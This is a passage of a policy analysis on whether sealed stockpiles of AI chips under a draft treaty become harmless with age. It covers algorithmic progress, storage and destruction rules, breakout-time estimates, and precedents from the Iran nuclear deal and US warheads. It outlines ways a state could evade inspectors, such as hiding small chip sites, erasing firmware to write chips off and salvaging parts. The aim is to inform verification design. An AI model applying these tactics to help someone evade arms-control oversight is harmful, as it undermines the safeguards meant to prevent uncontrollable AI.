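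*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), questions whether one rate applies to models of every size. They tested individual innovations in small training runs and added estimates from the literature. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier work. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with computation. When they included effects that grow with scale, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold for large models, or 2.2-fold a year.

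| Yearly gain | Basis | Effective work after 5 years, with 2 percent annual loss | Annual loss that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Upper limit at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 7 times | 33 percent |
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the interval, Ho and colleagues | 18 times | 45 percent |
| 2.2-fold | Large scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 47 times | 55 percent |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 220 times | 67 percent |
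| 5.3-fold | Fast end of the interval, Ho and colleagues | 3,700 times | 81 percent |

At every rate in the table, research would increase the stockpile's effective work faster than ageing would reduce it, but the total after five years could be anywhere from 7 to 3,700 times the original. The two studies cover a period before developers relied heavily on reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems at length, so neither directly measures progress in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of inference at fixed performance falls between 9- and 900-fold a year cannot replace such a measurement, because it reflects cheaper hardware and smaller models as well as better methods, and it covers running models instead of training them.

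Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery could make a stockpile that had seemed too small for a dangerous training run large enough within months.

Old chips might miss part of the gain from new algorithms. Developers test new methods on the hardware they have, and a method that relies on 4-bit arithmetic or on 72 closely linked accelerators would help an H100 less than a Rubin. This problem should be smaller when chip production has stopped, because researchers would have only the existing chips to work with and a reason to design methods for them. A shortage of chips could also slow the research itself, since many ideas have to be tested in training runs.

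Small thefts become more serious as less computation is needed. After five years at the threefold rate, 412 H100s could do the work that originally took 100,000. Inspectors would at first worry about the loss of whole halls, but by then they would have to notice the loss of a few dozen servers.

The same change makes hidden chips harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. Five years later, a violator would need only 41 H100s, which fit in six servers, for work that once needed 10,000. They therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of enforcement. They think control of declared facilities would stay more effective, because inspectors already monitor each chip there. On this reasoning, a sealed stockpile becomes more dangerous with time but remains easier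 to control than undeclared chips.

The draft treaty would restrict research as well as hardware to prevent this. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

### If both stop

Ageing determines what the stockpile can do only if chip production and algorithmic progress both stop. At a 2 percent annual loss, its capacity would fall by a third in 20 years and by half in 34. At a 10 percent loss, it would halve in less than seven years. Like the earlier scenarios, these figures assume a constant rate of loss, which is harder to believe over several decades.

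The sealed share might even rise, because the permitted fleet would keep wearing out in service and no new chips would replace the broken ones. If the two start equal, and sealed chips fail at 2 percent a year and working ones at 4 percent, roughly Titan's average, the sealed share would grow from 50 percent to 55 percent after ten years and 60 percent after twenty. Operators of the permitted fleet would then want the stored chips as spares, and the owners of the stored chips would have more reason to keep them than on the day they were sealed.

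With a physical loss of 2 percent a year, the stockpile's effective work grows if methods improve by more than about 2 percent a year, so a freeze on research would have to be nearly complete to prevent growth. Even the slowest rate in the table above is a gain of 50 percent. Scher and colleagues think a research ban could be verified partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Such measures might stop most progress, but they are unlikely to hold it below 2 percent a year for decades, especially as a useful idea may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

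### Huawei's stored dies and memory

Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend accelerators, has shown that older parts are valuable to an owner who can't freely buy new ones. American export controls bar it from using TSMC's factories, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Later in 2025, the analysis company TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C and found TSMC dies with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

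The memory was HBM2E, the generation used in the 80-gigabyte A100. Although it was two generations old by open-market standards, it was still going into one of China's most powerful accelerators.

The die stockpile was large relative to Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 100,000 Ascend 910Bs and 12,500 910Cs in each of the first three quarters of 2024, though it warns against taking these figures too literally. A 910B contains one processor die and a 910C contains two, so two million dies would have lasted four years at that rate. If Huawei used them all for 910Cs, they would make a million accelerators, equivalent to roughly 770,000 H100s at Epoch AI's conversion rate of about 0.77 H100s per 910C.

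Reaching that total requires enough memory for all the dies. Each package needs several HBM stacks, so once the stacks run out, the remaining dies can't be made into accelerators, even if they are still in good condition. A sealed stockpile of finished modules would not have this problem, because the memory is already in the package.

Even with the stored parts, Huawei remained behind its American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Huawei's dies and memory had been stored for a few years at most, so their use provides little evidence about ageing over ten or twenty years. But it shows that a government or company cut off from new supplies may use old components that buyers elsewhere would no longer want.

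## How storage rules change the rate of loss

The loss rates used so far depend on materials, air and spare parts. They also depend on the agreement, which sets who may open the store, what they may repair and what happens to a chip that fails. Two identical stockpiles under different agreements could therefore contain very different numbers of working accelerators after ten years.

### Four rules for the same stockpile

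The table shows the effect of four possible rules on 100,000 sealed accelerators. It assumes that 2 percent of stored chips fail each year without maintenance and 0.5 percent with it, which are the rates from the middle and best of the earlier scenarios. Under the third rule, stored chips also replace failed ones in a permitted fleet of 100,000, where 4 percent fail each year. Under the fourth, inspectors pick 10,000 chips a year at random for destruction.

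| Rule | Working chips in store after 5 years | After 10 years | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners maintain and test stored chips | 97,500 | 95,100 | Every visit, test and part that enters or leaves |
| Chips stay sealed without maintenance | 90,400 | 81,700 | Seals and cameras |
| Stored chips replace failed ones one for one | 71,200 | 45,100 | Every failure and exchange |
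| Destruction on a fixed schedule | 45,200 | 0 | Every destruction, and seals on the rest |

Maintenance keeps the most chips working because technicians can renew the desiccant, treat the capacitors and find a shared defect while spare parts still exist. It also best preserves the chips' value as a hedge, since the owner knows how many work and has staff who can restart them.

However, testing the chips means running computations on them. If all 100,000 chips were H100s and ran together for two days at half their rated speed, they would perform about 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than eight times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. The same test on one disconnected server with eight H100s would take about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, well below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. Inspectors could therefore restrict tests to servers without network cables. They would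 also have to make sure that technicians did not smuggle out a working module and leave a dead one in its place.

Testing a sample would avoid most of this work. If 300 modules chosen at random all start, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in the whole store is below 1 percent. They would need to open only a few crates.

Sealing the chips without maintenance is easiest for inspectors, but it leaves everyone uncertain about the chips' condition. In the earlier scenarios, between 34,900 and 95,100 chips still worked after ten years. This uncertainty makes the stockpile less useful as a hedge but no less threatening, because an owner who might need the chips in an emergency has to plan for the low figure, while a neighbour who fears them has to plan for the high one.

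One-for-one replacement would empty the owner's store in about 20 years, but the chips that leave it would keep the permitted fleet at full strength. After ten years, the store and the fleet together would have about 145,000 working accelerators, compared with 148,000 without replacement. A government that broke out could seize both, so the rule hardly changes its total capacity.

Another form of the rule would let factories make replacements for chips that fail in storage, which would cancel the effect of ageing. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar provision, under which its governing council may cap the world's annual production of AI chips at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest growth but prevents stockpiling. The replacement rule would have to count computing capacity or require the same model. If the owner could exchange 2,000 failed H100s for 2,000 Rubins,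 the new chips would have the 16-bit capacity of about 8,000 H100s.

Scheduled destruction eliminates the stockpile by a known date, however well the chips age. If owners chose which chips to destroy, they would hand over the dead ones first, and about 50,000 would still work after five years instead of 45,200. The stockpile's hedge value would fall on a public timetable, so an owner who doubted the agreement might prefer to leave it early, while there were still chips to take.

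Better algorithms can also outweigh the losses from a slow schedule. If methods improve threefold a year, the stockpile's effective work keeps growing until the ninth year, when the roughly 8,300 chips still working could do about 1,600 times as much as the whole stockpile at the start. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, effective work would still grow until about the seventh year. Destroying most of the chips in the first years would prevent much of this growth, but it would also quickly remove most of the hedge.

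### Why a broken chip still counts

Each of these rules needs a way to decide when a chip no longer counts as functional. Article V, paragraph 7 of the draft counts broken, defective and surplus chips as functional until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they may not salvage or resell the parts unless the technical body expressly allows it.

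The rule is strict because an inspector can't easily tell a dead chip from a repairable one. A module that does not start may have a broken memory stack, a poor contact or damaged firmware in its boot chip, and these faults look the same from outside. An owner could erase the firmware on purpose, have the module written off and restore it later with a cheap programming device.

Parts from several dead machines may also be enough to build a working one. If an owner has 600 servers with only a bad main board and 400 with only a bad power supply, technicians could repair the 400 with power supplies from the 600. In 100 days, the 400 repaired servers, with eight H100s each, could do about 14 times as much computation as the draft's training limit allows. Inspectors who had removed all 1,000 dead servers from their list would not be looking for the repaired ones.

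The draft requires owners to submit a register of their chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. Because of paragraph 7, the number in the register does not fall as chips age. A register that started with 100,000 accelerators would still list 100,000 after ten years at a 2 percent annual loss, although only about 81,700 would still work. The register would therefore overstate the danger, which is a less serious error than understating it.

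The ban on salvage would stop owners from moving good parts between broken servers, so they would have to buy new parts or run fewer servers.

The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex. Cutting a module's circuit board in half would probably not be enough, because a skilled workshop could move an undamaged package to another board. Shredding the package would make repair impossible.

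### Stored centrifuges under the Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for a monitored store of working machines is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, including the United States. It restricted Iran's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. According to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal, Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and give up most of its enriched uranium. These steps were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

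The deal let Iran keep the removed machines in storage. Under EEAS's *Annex I*, the text of the deal's nuclear rules published by the European Union's diplomatic service, they went into Hall B of the underground plant at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them continuously. Once the agency confirmed that an IR-1, Iran's oldest and most common model, had failed, Iran could replace it with one from storage. Iran could build new IR-1s only if the number in storage fell to 500 or below, and then only enough to keep it at 500.

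Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argued in 2015 that destroying Iran's spare centrifuges, as some critics wanted, would be the worst option because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements. A lawful factory would make it harder for intelligence services to notice parts going to a secret site. The article also argued that reinstalling the some 13,000 stored centrifuges would be slow and conspicuous. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in one year and 6,000 in the next, and at that pace reinstalling them would have taken more than two years.

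A year later, Iran's nuclear chief said the country could restore its old capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, called this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. Iran had stored the centrifuges intact, along with their piping, cooling systems and electronics, and its technicians had plenty of practice. The two informed estimates of the restart delay differed by a factor of nearly twenty. Nobody tested either one, because Iran never tried to reinstall everything at once.

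A breakout would have required only some of the stored machines. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) estimated that breakout time would fall from 12 months to seven if Iran brought back only its roughly 1,000 stored IR-2ms, which are more powerful than IR-1s. JINSA (2022), an American security institute, made a similar calculation for a possible renewal of the deal and estimated a breakout time of 6.5 months. About 1,860 advanced machines would have gone into storage, with the capacity of some 8,000 IR-1s, while Iran could have kept at most 5,060 IR-1s running. Inspectors of a mixed chip stockpile would likewise need to guard the newest chips most closely, even if they were a small part of the total.

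The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Murphy (2021) reported in *Iran Deepens Breach of Nuclear Deal at Underground Enrichment Site* that a first group of IR-2ms started enriching uranium at the underground plant in 2020, and that a second group of 174 had joined it by February 2021. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022) reported in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that by September 2022 the plant had six such groups, along with 36 groups of IR-1s instead of the permitted 30. Six groups of 174 make about 1,040 IR-2ms, slightly fewer than Iran had put into storage.

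Iran's centrifuges had evidently not worn out in storage. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* found that by 2021 neither ordinary failures nor sabotage at Natanz that April had substantially reduced the number of IR-1s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* shows that the number of installed advanced machines was rising rapidly by late 2021. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* quotes the institute's advice that any renewed deal should require destroying these machines instead of storing them.

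The replacement rule caused problems even while the deal was in force. In 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that Iran appeared to be making, or trying to make, more replacement parts than it could justify. The deal required production to be "consistent" with Iran's plans but did not define the word. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* reports that Iran has not let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production since early 2021. Without a reliable inventory, inspectors can't tell whether a newly installed machine is a replacement or an addition.

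In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes most of the enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, but Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites by November 2026. Iran Watch counts nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges that stood idle before the attack, some of which might be salvageable. It estimates that if most of Iran's uranium and some centrifuges were recoverable, Iran could make the fuel for a small arsenal less than a month after setting up a secret plant. If little or nothing was recoverable, making the fuel could take several years. Paragraph 7 of the draft treaty is meant to prevent this kind of uncertainty by not letting a party write off damaged machines until someone has verified their destruction.

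The comparison between centrifuges and chips fails in several ways. Centrifuges break if technicians install or balance them carelessly, but racks left in their data centre need no such work, so the argument that reinstallation is slow and visible applies better to loose modules. Iran could also build its own centrifuges, while few countries can make advanced accelerators. Destroying spare chips would therefore set most owners back much further than destroying centrifuges would set back Iran, and replacements would come from a few well-known factories that inspectors could monitor. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model, while the enrichment work needed for a bomb stays nearly constant.

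### Inactive American warheads

The United States keeps part of its nuclear arsenal inactive instead of destroying it. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a Defense Department handbook, explains that warheads contain parts with limited lives, including batteries, neutron generators and components filled with tritium. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the explosion more powerful, and half of it decays in about 12 years. Technicians regularly replace these parts in active warheads. In inactive ones, they remove the tritium as soon as practical and return it to a national repository, but may leave other expired parts in place until someone decides to reactivate the warhead.

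The handbook defines six readiness states for warheads, three active and three inactive. Inactive "hedge" warheads receive design updates and can return to service within a set time. Warheads in the lowest state, the inactive reserve, get no further updates and are kept in case others develop a technical fault. TWZ's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* reports that the official stockpile excludes retired warheads, which the government considers non-functional. The draft AI treaty, however, would still count retired chips.

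This arrangement shows that an owner can lower readiness in steps and still plan how long each step would take to reverse. Sampling helps keep those plans realistic. Technicians take apart randomly chosen warheads and test their components, then may reassemble them and return them to the inactive stock. The United States has a strong reason to keep this reserve because it ended warhead production in 1991 and, according to DoD, can't replace a warhead once it has been dismantled. An owner of accelerators would have the same reason to keep a reserve if chip production stopped.

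But the American system is not designed to reassure anyone else. The government holds both the warheads and the tritium, and it can recombine them without a foreign inspector's approval. Accelerators also have no equivalent of tritium. The parts of a server that expire soonest are mostly cheap and easy to replace, so neglecting them would not lower readiness by a predictable amount. To copy the American arrangement, the parties would have to remove a working part and store it elsewhere.

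### Storing key parts apart

A few rules in the Iran nuclear deal focused on rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders at the core of centrifuges, which are the hardest component to make. The EEAS text of the deal required Iran to disable one group of centrifuges by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. After eight years, Iran could start building two advanced models, but without rotors for the first two years. Inspectors were to number and track every rotor tube for 20 years. For most of the removed machines, though, the pipework and electronics were stored in the same hall as the centrifuges, so a government that took over the hall would have had everything it needed to use them again.

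Keeping a part in another place, under someone else's control, delays a restart only by the quickest way around the problem:

added delay = the shortest of (time to recover the part, time to buy another, time to make a substitute)

Ordinary power supplies and drives are poor choices because many companies sell them. Boot chips are also poor choices because an owner with a copy of the signed firmware can program new ones. High-bandwidth memory would be very hard to replace, but technicians can't take it out of the package and put it back. The boards that hold eight modules and the NVSwitch chips that link them are more promising. Few companies make these boards, and only Nvidia supplies the switches. Without the switches, the accelerators could still calculate, but they would exchange data much more slowly during training.

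The arrangement would fail if even a small number of parts were diverted. A complete set of parts for 125 servers would let a government run 1,000 H100s, which in 100 days could do about four times as much computation as the draft allows. The custodian would therefore have to account for almost every compatible part in the world, including those in repair shops and scrapped machines. A government could also make substitutes in secret and break the seals only once the substitutes were ready. Other countries would then get almost none of the warning that removing the parts was meant to give them.

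The delay can grow or shrink during storage. A part may become harder to buy when its manufacturer stops making it and the remaining stock runs out. But over ten years, other companies also have time to learn to copy it, especially if owners of permitted machines want spares.

Who holds the removed parts affects the stored chips' value as a hedge against cheating, just as the choice of signatories does when several countries must sign a licence. If two rivals held each other's parts, neither could restart its chips if the other cheated. A neutral country could hold both sets, but each owner would then depend on that country's judgement in a crisis. Removing parts also makes testing harder, because custodians would have to bring some of them back for every test.

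The register required by the draft treaty covers only the chips and the links between them. If the parties chose to store another part separately, they would have to add it to the treaty's register and track its production as well.

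## Does ageing make a sealed stockpile nearly as safe as a destroyed one?

A government that wants to keep its surplus accelerators can argue that they will become harmless under seal, so destroying them would hardly make other countries safer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Stored chips fail, and newer chips overtake those that still work.
2. A party that breaks out of the agreement needs chips that can compete with everyone else's.
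3. An old stockpile therefore shortens its owner's breakout time only slightly, compared with having no stockpile.
4. Keeping the stockpile therefore costs other countries little safety.

The annotated draft treaty in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives some support to the claim that chips soon stop mattering. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. According to the notes, chips typically last only a few years, so a sale has a fairly short effect, while a factory can supply chips for many years. The main concern in the notes is a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Scher and colleagues use nearly the same wording, so the two drafts should not be counted as independent support.

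Factories matter more than chips in the long run. Buying a million H100s once never provides more than a million, while a factory that makes a million a year supplies ten million in ten years. But the notes are about which exports to control most tightly, and how long a chip lasts in use is a poor guide to how long it lasts in sealed storage.

### When newer chips offer a faster route

The argument is strongest when the agreement lets a large fleet of newer chips keep running. Suppose a country has a permitted fleet of 20 million H100-equivalents and a million H100s under seal. It seizes the fleet for a prohibited training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed and the work divides perfectly among them, the run takes 35 hours. Adding the sealed chips would shorten it by less than two hours. In practice they would contribute nothing, because the run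 would end before anyone could restart them.

Plan A would create a fleet of this kind. In the scenario described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, progress in AI software pauses from about 2030 while computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A sealed reserve as large as the whole 2030 stock would equal about 1 percent of the running fleet in 2033 and 0.01 percent in 2040.

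In such a world, destroying the old chips would achieve little because the country could already break out within days. The comparison therefore gives other countries no reason to feel safe, and it is a better argument for limiting the permitted fleet than for ignoring the stockpile.

The comparison also assumes that the newer chips remain available when the agreement fails, but Plan A is designed so that they would not. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a breakdown of the deal would lead to the destruction of all computing power built after the deal was made. Each side could use kill switches in the other's chips, or attack data centres that the other had agreed to build in third countries.

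Forethought notes that the plan exempts chips in "cold storage", which the parties hold in the same proportions as before the deal, with 80 percent in the United States, 8 percent in China and 12 percent elsewhere. If the destruction worked, these old chips could go from a tiny fraction of the world's computing power to most of it within days, and the American advantage over China would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. If ageing had disabled half the American chips but none of the Chinese ones, the ratio would be 5:1.

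Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the destruction, because the economic cost would be enormous and certain. If they didn't, the newer chips would survive and the old ones would again hardly matter. How much a sealed stockpile matters can therefore depend less on its condition than on what happens to other chips in a crisis.

### Falling behind and breaking out

Sealed chips would not necessarily become obsolete under an agreement, because Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more energy-efficient designs. Factories could keep making existing designs, but few or no new generations would come out while an H100 sealed on the first day was in storage. Only physical failure would then weaken the stockpile, and in the middle scenario described earlier, about 82 percent of the chips still work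 after ten years.

Where newer chips keep arriving, a violator needs them in an open race, because a rival with faster chips can finish first. But if the other parties are still complying, the violator only has to finish before they stop it. Enough old chips can do the same work as newer ones, but they use more electricity, which would make a secret site harder to hide. The extra demand would matter much less to a government that had openly broken the seals in a declared data centre.

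This is the basis of the objection that danger depends on absolute capacity, not rank. The draft treaty is meant to prevent systems that their own makers can't control, and such a system would be no less dangerous if it were trained on old chips. A defender of the argument could reply that countries with better chips could build defences or match whatever the violator produced. That may be true of an ordinary military technology, but it is a weak reply if the system's makers can't control it.

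*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project. In the open race that followed a breakdown, old chips would compete with whatever newer ones had survived or could be made. Their main advantage would be that they already exist. A government that could restart them in a month might finish a training run before a rival had installed new chips.

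### How much time failed chips add

The following formula gives a rough breakout time for a single training run:

breakout time = restart delay + required FLOP / (chips × surviving share × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the rated number of operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the chips achieve in practice. Take one million H100s at 40 percent utilisation and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, twice as large as the biggest in Epoch AI's overview. If every chip works, the computing takes:

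10<sup>27</sup> / (10<sup>6</sup> × 1 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

It takes 37 days if a fifth of the chips have failed and 59 days if half have. Losing half the stockpile therefore gives other countries one more month.

The restart delay is harder to estimate, since nobody has restarted a stockpile of this size. The assumed delays in the table are one month for well-maintained racks still in their data centre, four months for neglected racks that need many repairs, and a year for loose modules without a building. A million H100s would need a gigawatt-scale site, and the fastest planned construction time for one is about a year.

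| Restart delay | All chips work | A fifth have failed | Half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59 days | 67 days | 89 days |
| 4 months | 149 days | 157 days | 179 days |
| 12 months | 394 days | 402 days | 424 days |

For the loose modules, losing half the chips lengthens the total by only 7 percent. Storing loose modules rather than racks in place changes the total by 11 months, a far larger effect.

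The formula also assumes that no chip starts work until all are ready. Suppose that half a million chips are ready after 30 days and the rest after 60. Waiting for all of them would give a breakout time of 89 days. Starting with the first half would cut that to 74 days, if the owner could add the others during the run.

An owner might also not have to wait for a single large data centre to be built. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads a training run over several data centres, could let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on a large model. A million H100s would fill 200 such sites. Exchanging data between sites would lower utilisation, but some of the buildings might already exist.

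Whether a few extra weeks matter depends on how fast other countries can react. With a restart delay of one month, the failure of half the chips changes the outcome only if they need between 59 and 89 days to stop the run. With a faster response they would succeed even if every chip worked, and with a slower one they would fail even if half the chips were dead.

Several provisions of the draft are meant to make the reaction fast. The draft concentrates chips in declared facilities partly because others can watch and disable them more easily there. It also allows members to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, attack hardware used for a serious violation.

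But other countries may have much less warning than the breakout times in the table, because they can react only once they notice a breakout attempt. Before touching the seals, an owner can collect spare parts, prepare the training data and rehearse the restart on a few permitted machines.

### Making new chips after destruction

If the parties had destroyed the chips, the violator would have to make or buy new ones before starting the same run. The wait would depend mainly on how fast factories could produce them.

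Factories that were still running could replace a million H100s in less than seven weeks of production, at the rate Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A new order would take longer, because advanced chips usually spend several months in manufacturing and packaging, and must then be built into servers. A country that controlled the whole process might need six months to a year. Forethought argues that destroying a violator's data centres under Plan A would not be enough, because the violator could soon rebuild them if its factories survived.

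Most countries don't control such factories. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track every new chip from fabrication to installation, and members would normally refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement. A country without a secret supplier would have to build its own chip industry. The estimate by Scher and colleagues of a decade or more applies if no factories are left anywhere, but they give no calculation for it. They also write that destroying chips lengthens breakout time only if algorithms don't improve.

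| What the violator starts with | Rough time before training can begin |
|---|---|
| Sealed racks in their data centre | 1 to 4 months |
| Sealed loose modules, but no building | About a year |
| No chips, but its own working factories | 6 to 12 months, or longer if it also needs a building |
| No chips, and no factories anywhere | A decade or more |

The two middle rows show a case in which destroying the stockpile adds little safety. If a country has to spend a year building a data centre anyway, its factories can make new chips during that year. The old modules would then save it money but almost no time.

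For the other cases, one can ask how many chips would have to fail before ageing delayed a run as much as destruction would:

surviving share = computing time / (computing time + extra delay from destruction)

The computing time is 29 days, which is how long the run takes when every chip works. The extra delay is the time needed to make new chips minus the time needed to restart old ones. The last two columns of the table use the middle and worst loss rates from the earlier scenarios.

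| Extra delay from destruction | Share that could still work | Years of storage at 2 percent loss a year | Years at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 percent | 98 | 19 |
| 1 year | 7.4 percent | 129 | 25 |
| 10 years | 0.8 percent | 239 | 46 |

A constant loss rate over two centuries is an unreliable forecast, and a shared defect could disable a stockpile much sooner. Even so, ageing would have to disable nearly all the chips to have almost the same effect as destroying both the chips and the factories.

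### Other stockpiles and other training runs

The example depends heavily on the choice of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run, and nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set the draft's limit low because of it. The table gives the computing time at 40 percent utilisation if every chip works.

| Stored H100s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
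|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 10 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If half the chips have failed, every time in the table doubles. In the lower left, this adds only hours or days, so the total time depends mostly on the restart delay. In the upper right, the stockpile is too small for the run even when all its chips work. Ageing makes the most difference between these extremes. With 100,000 H100s and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, losing half the chips adds almost ten months, which might give other countries enough time to negotiate, impose sanctions and then intervene.

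A violator might also need much less computation to train an existing model further than to train a new one. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. A thousand H100s would reach that limit in less than three days.

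Algorithmic progress moves a stockpile to the left in this table. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, the stockpile moves one column about every two years. At 1.5-fold a year, the slowest rate discussed earlier, each column takes nearly six years. Physical failure moves the stockpile up the table, because each row has a tenth as many chips as the one below. Moving up one row takes 22 years at a 10 percent annual loss and 114 years at 2 percent.

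The agreement would also ban the relevant research, which answers this objection as long as the ban works. The claim that time makes the stockpile safe then depends on inspectors who monitor researchers. If they miss an important discovery, old chips can become more dangerous without anyone touching them.

### Running many AI systems

A government might want its chips back to run existing AI systems rather than train a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft is mainly designed to prevent training. If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control inference too.

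The breakout formula fits this case badly because the owner doesn't have to complete a fixed number of operations before the chips become useful. The first servers to restart can begin work while technicians repair the others. If each server with eight H100s runs 100 copies of a model, a million H100s could run 12.5 million copies. Even if half the chips had failed, the owner could still run more than 6 million.

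If the copies are doing AI research, losing chips may slow them less than it would slow a training run. Forethought uses an estimate from Plan A that ten times as much computing power makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. By that estimate, the same progress would take 1.6 times as long with half the chips, while a training run would take twice as long. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the same progress would take only 1.4 times as long. Neither figure was measured, but both reflect a common view that research depends on more than the number of chips.

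Newer chips have a larger advantage in inference than in training, so an old stockpile becomes uncompetitive faster for inference. This gap would matter to a company that sells model outputs in large volumes, or to a country racing a better-equipped rival. It gives less protection against a government that has enough electricity and wants to run a few million AI programmers for a month. That government could also use the chips after the month ended, because a trained model still needs hardware to run on.

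### If old chips are worth little

If old chips lose their value, that can also be a reason to destroy them, because compensating their owners becomes cheaper. If a stored H100 would fetch only $1,000, compensating the owners of a million of them would cost $1 billion, a thirtieth of what they paid, and even doubling the offer would bring the total to only $2 billion. Destroying the chips would also save the parties decades of guarding and inspection. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes buyouts of this kind for companies, and perhaps a large premium for people who hand in chips missing from the records.

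This is a strong objection, because it turns the defender's own premise against storage. There are three replies to it, of unequal quality.

One reason to store chips rather than destroy them is that the parties can destroy a stored chip later but can't restore a shredded one. The resale price is also the wrong measure of the loss if the factories have closed, because no amount of money would then buy a replacement. Even when factories are running, a shortage can make old chips valuable again, as the rise in H100 rents during 2026 showed.

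A decision to delay destroying the stockpile may also be hard to reverse. Forethought argues that an agreement should start with little computing power, because adding more later would be easier than persuading people to destroy hugely valuable hardware. By the same reasoning, the best time to destroy a stockpile is when its chips are worth little. If a shortage made them valuable again, their owners would have a stronger reason to refuse to destroy them, perhaps just as better algorithms were making the chips more dangerous.

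Another reply is that the parties may later permit more uses. Finke recommends that an agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for safe AI development. Governments could not know at signing what that organisation would allow. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets its technical body make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including training runs above the normal limit. Stored chips could do some of this work.

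This reply conflicts with the premise that old chips are nearly useless. If newer chips are plentiful, they can do the permitted work with less electricity, and the old ones add little. If production has stopped, the old chips may be badly needed, but they would also be a large part of what a violator could use. The same computing capacity makes them useful for permitted work and for violations, so a defender of storage can't count it as a benefit and ignore it as a risk.

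The most persuasive reply is the fear that a rival has hidden some of its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the plan's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips.

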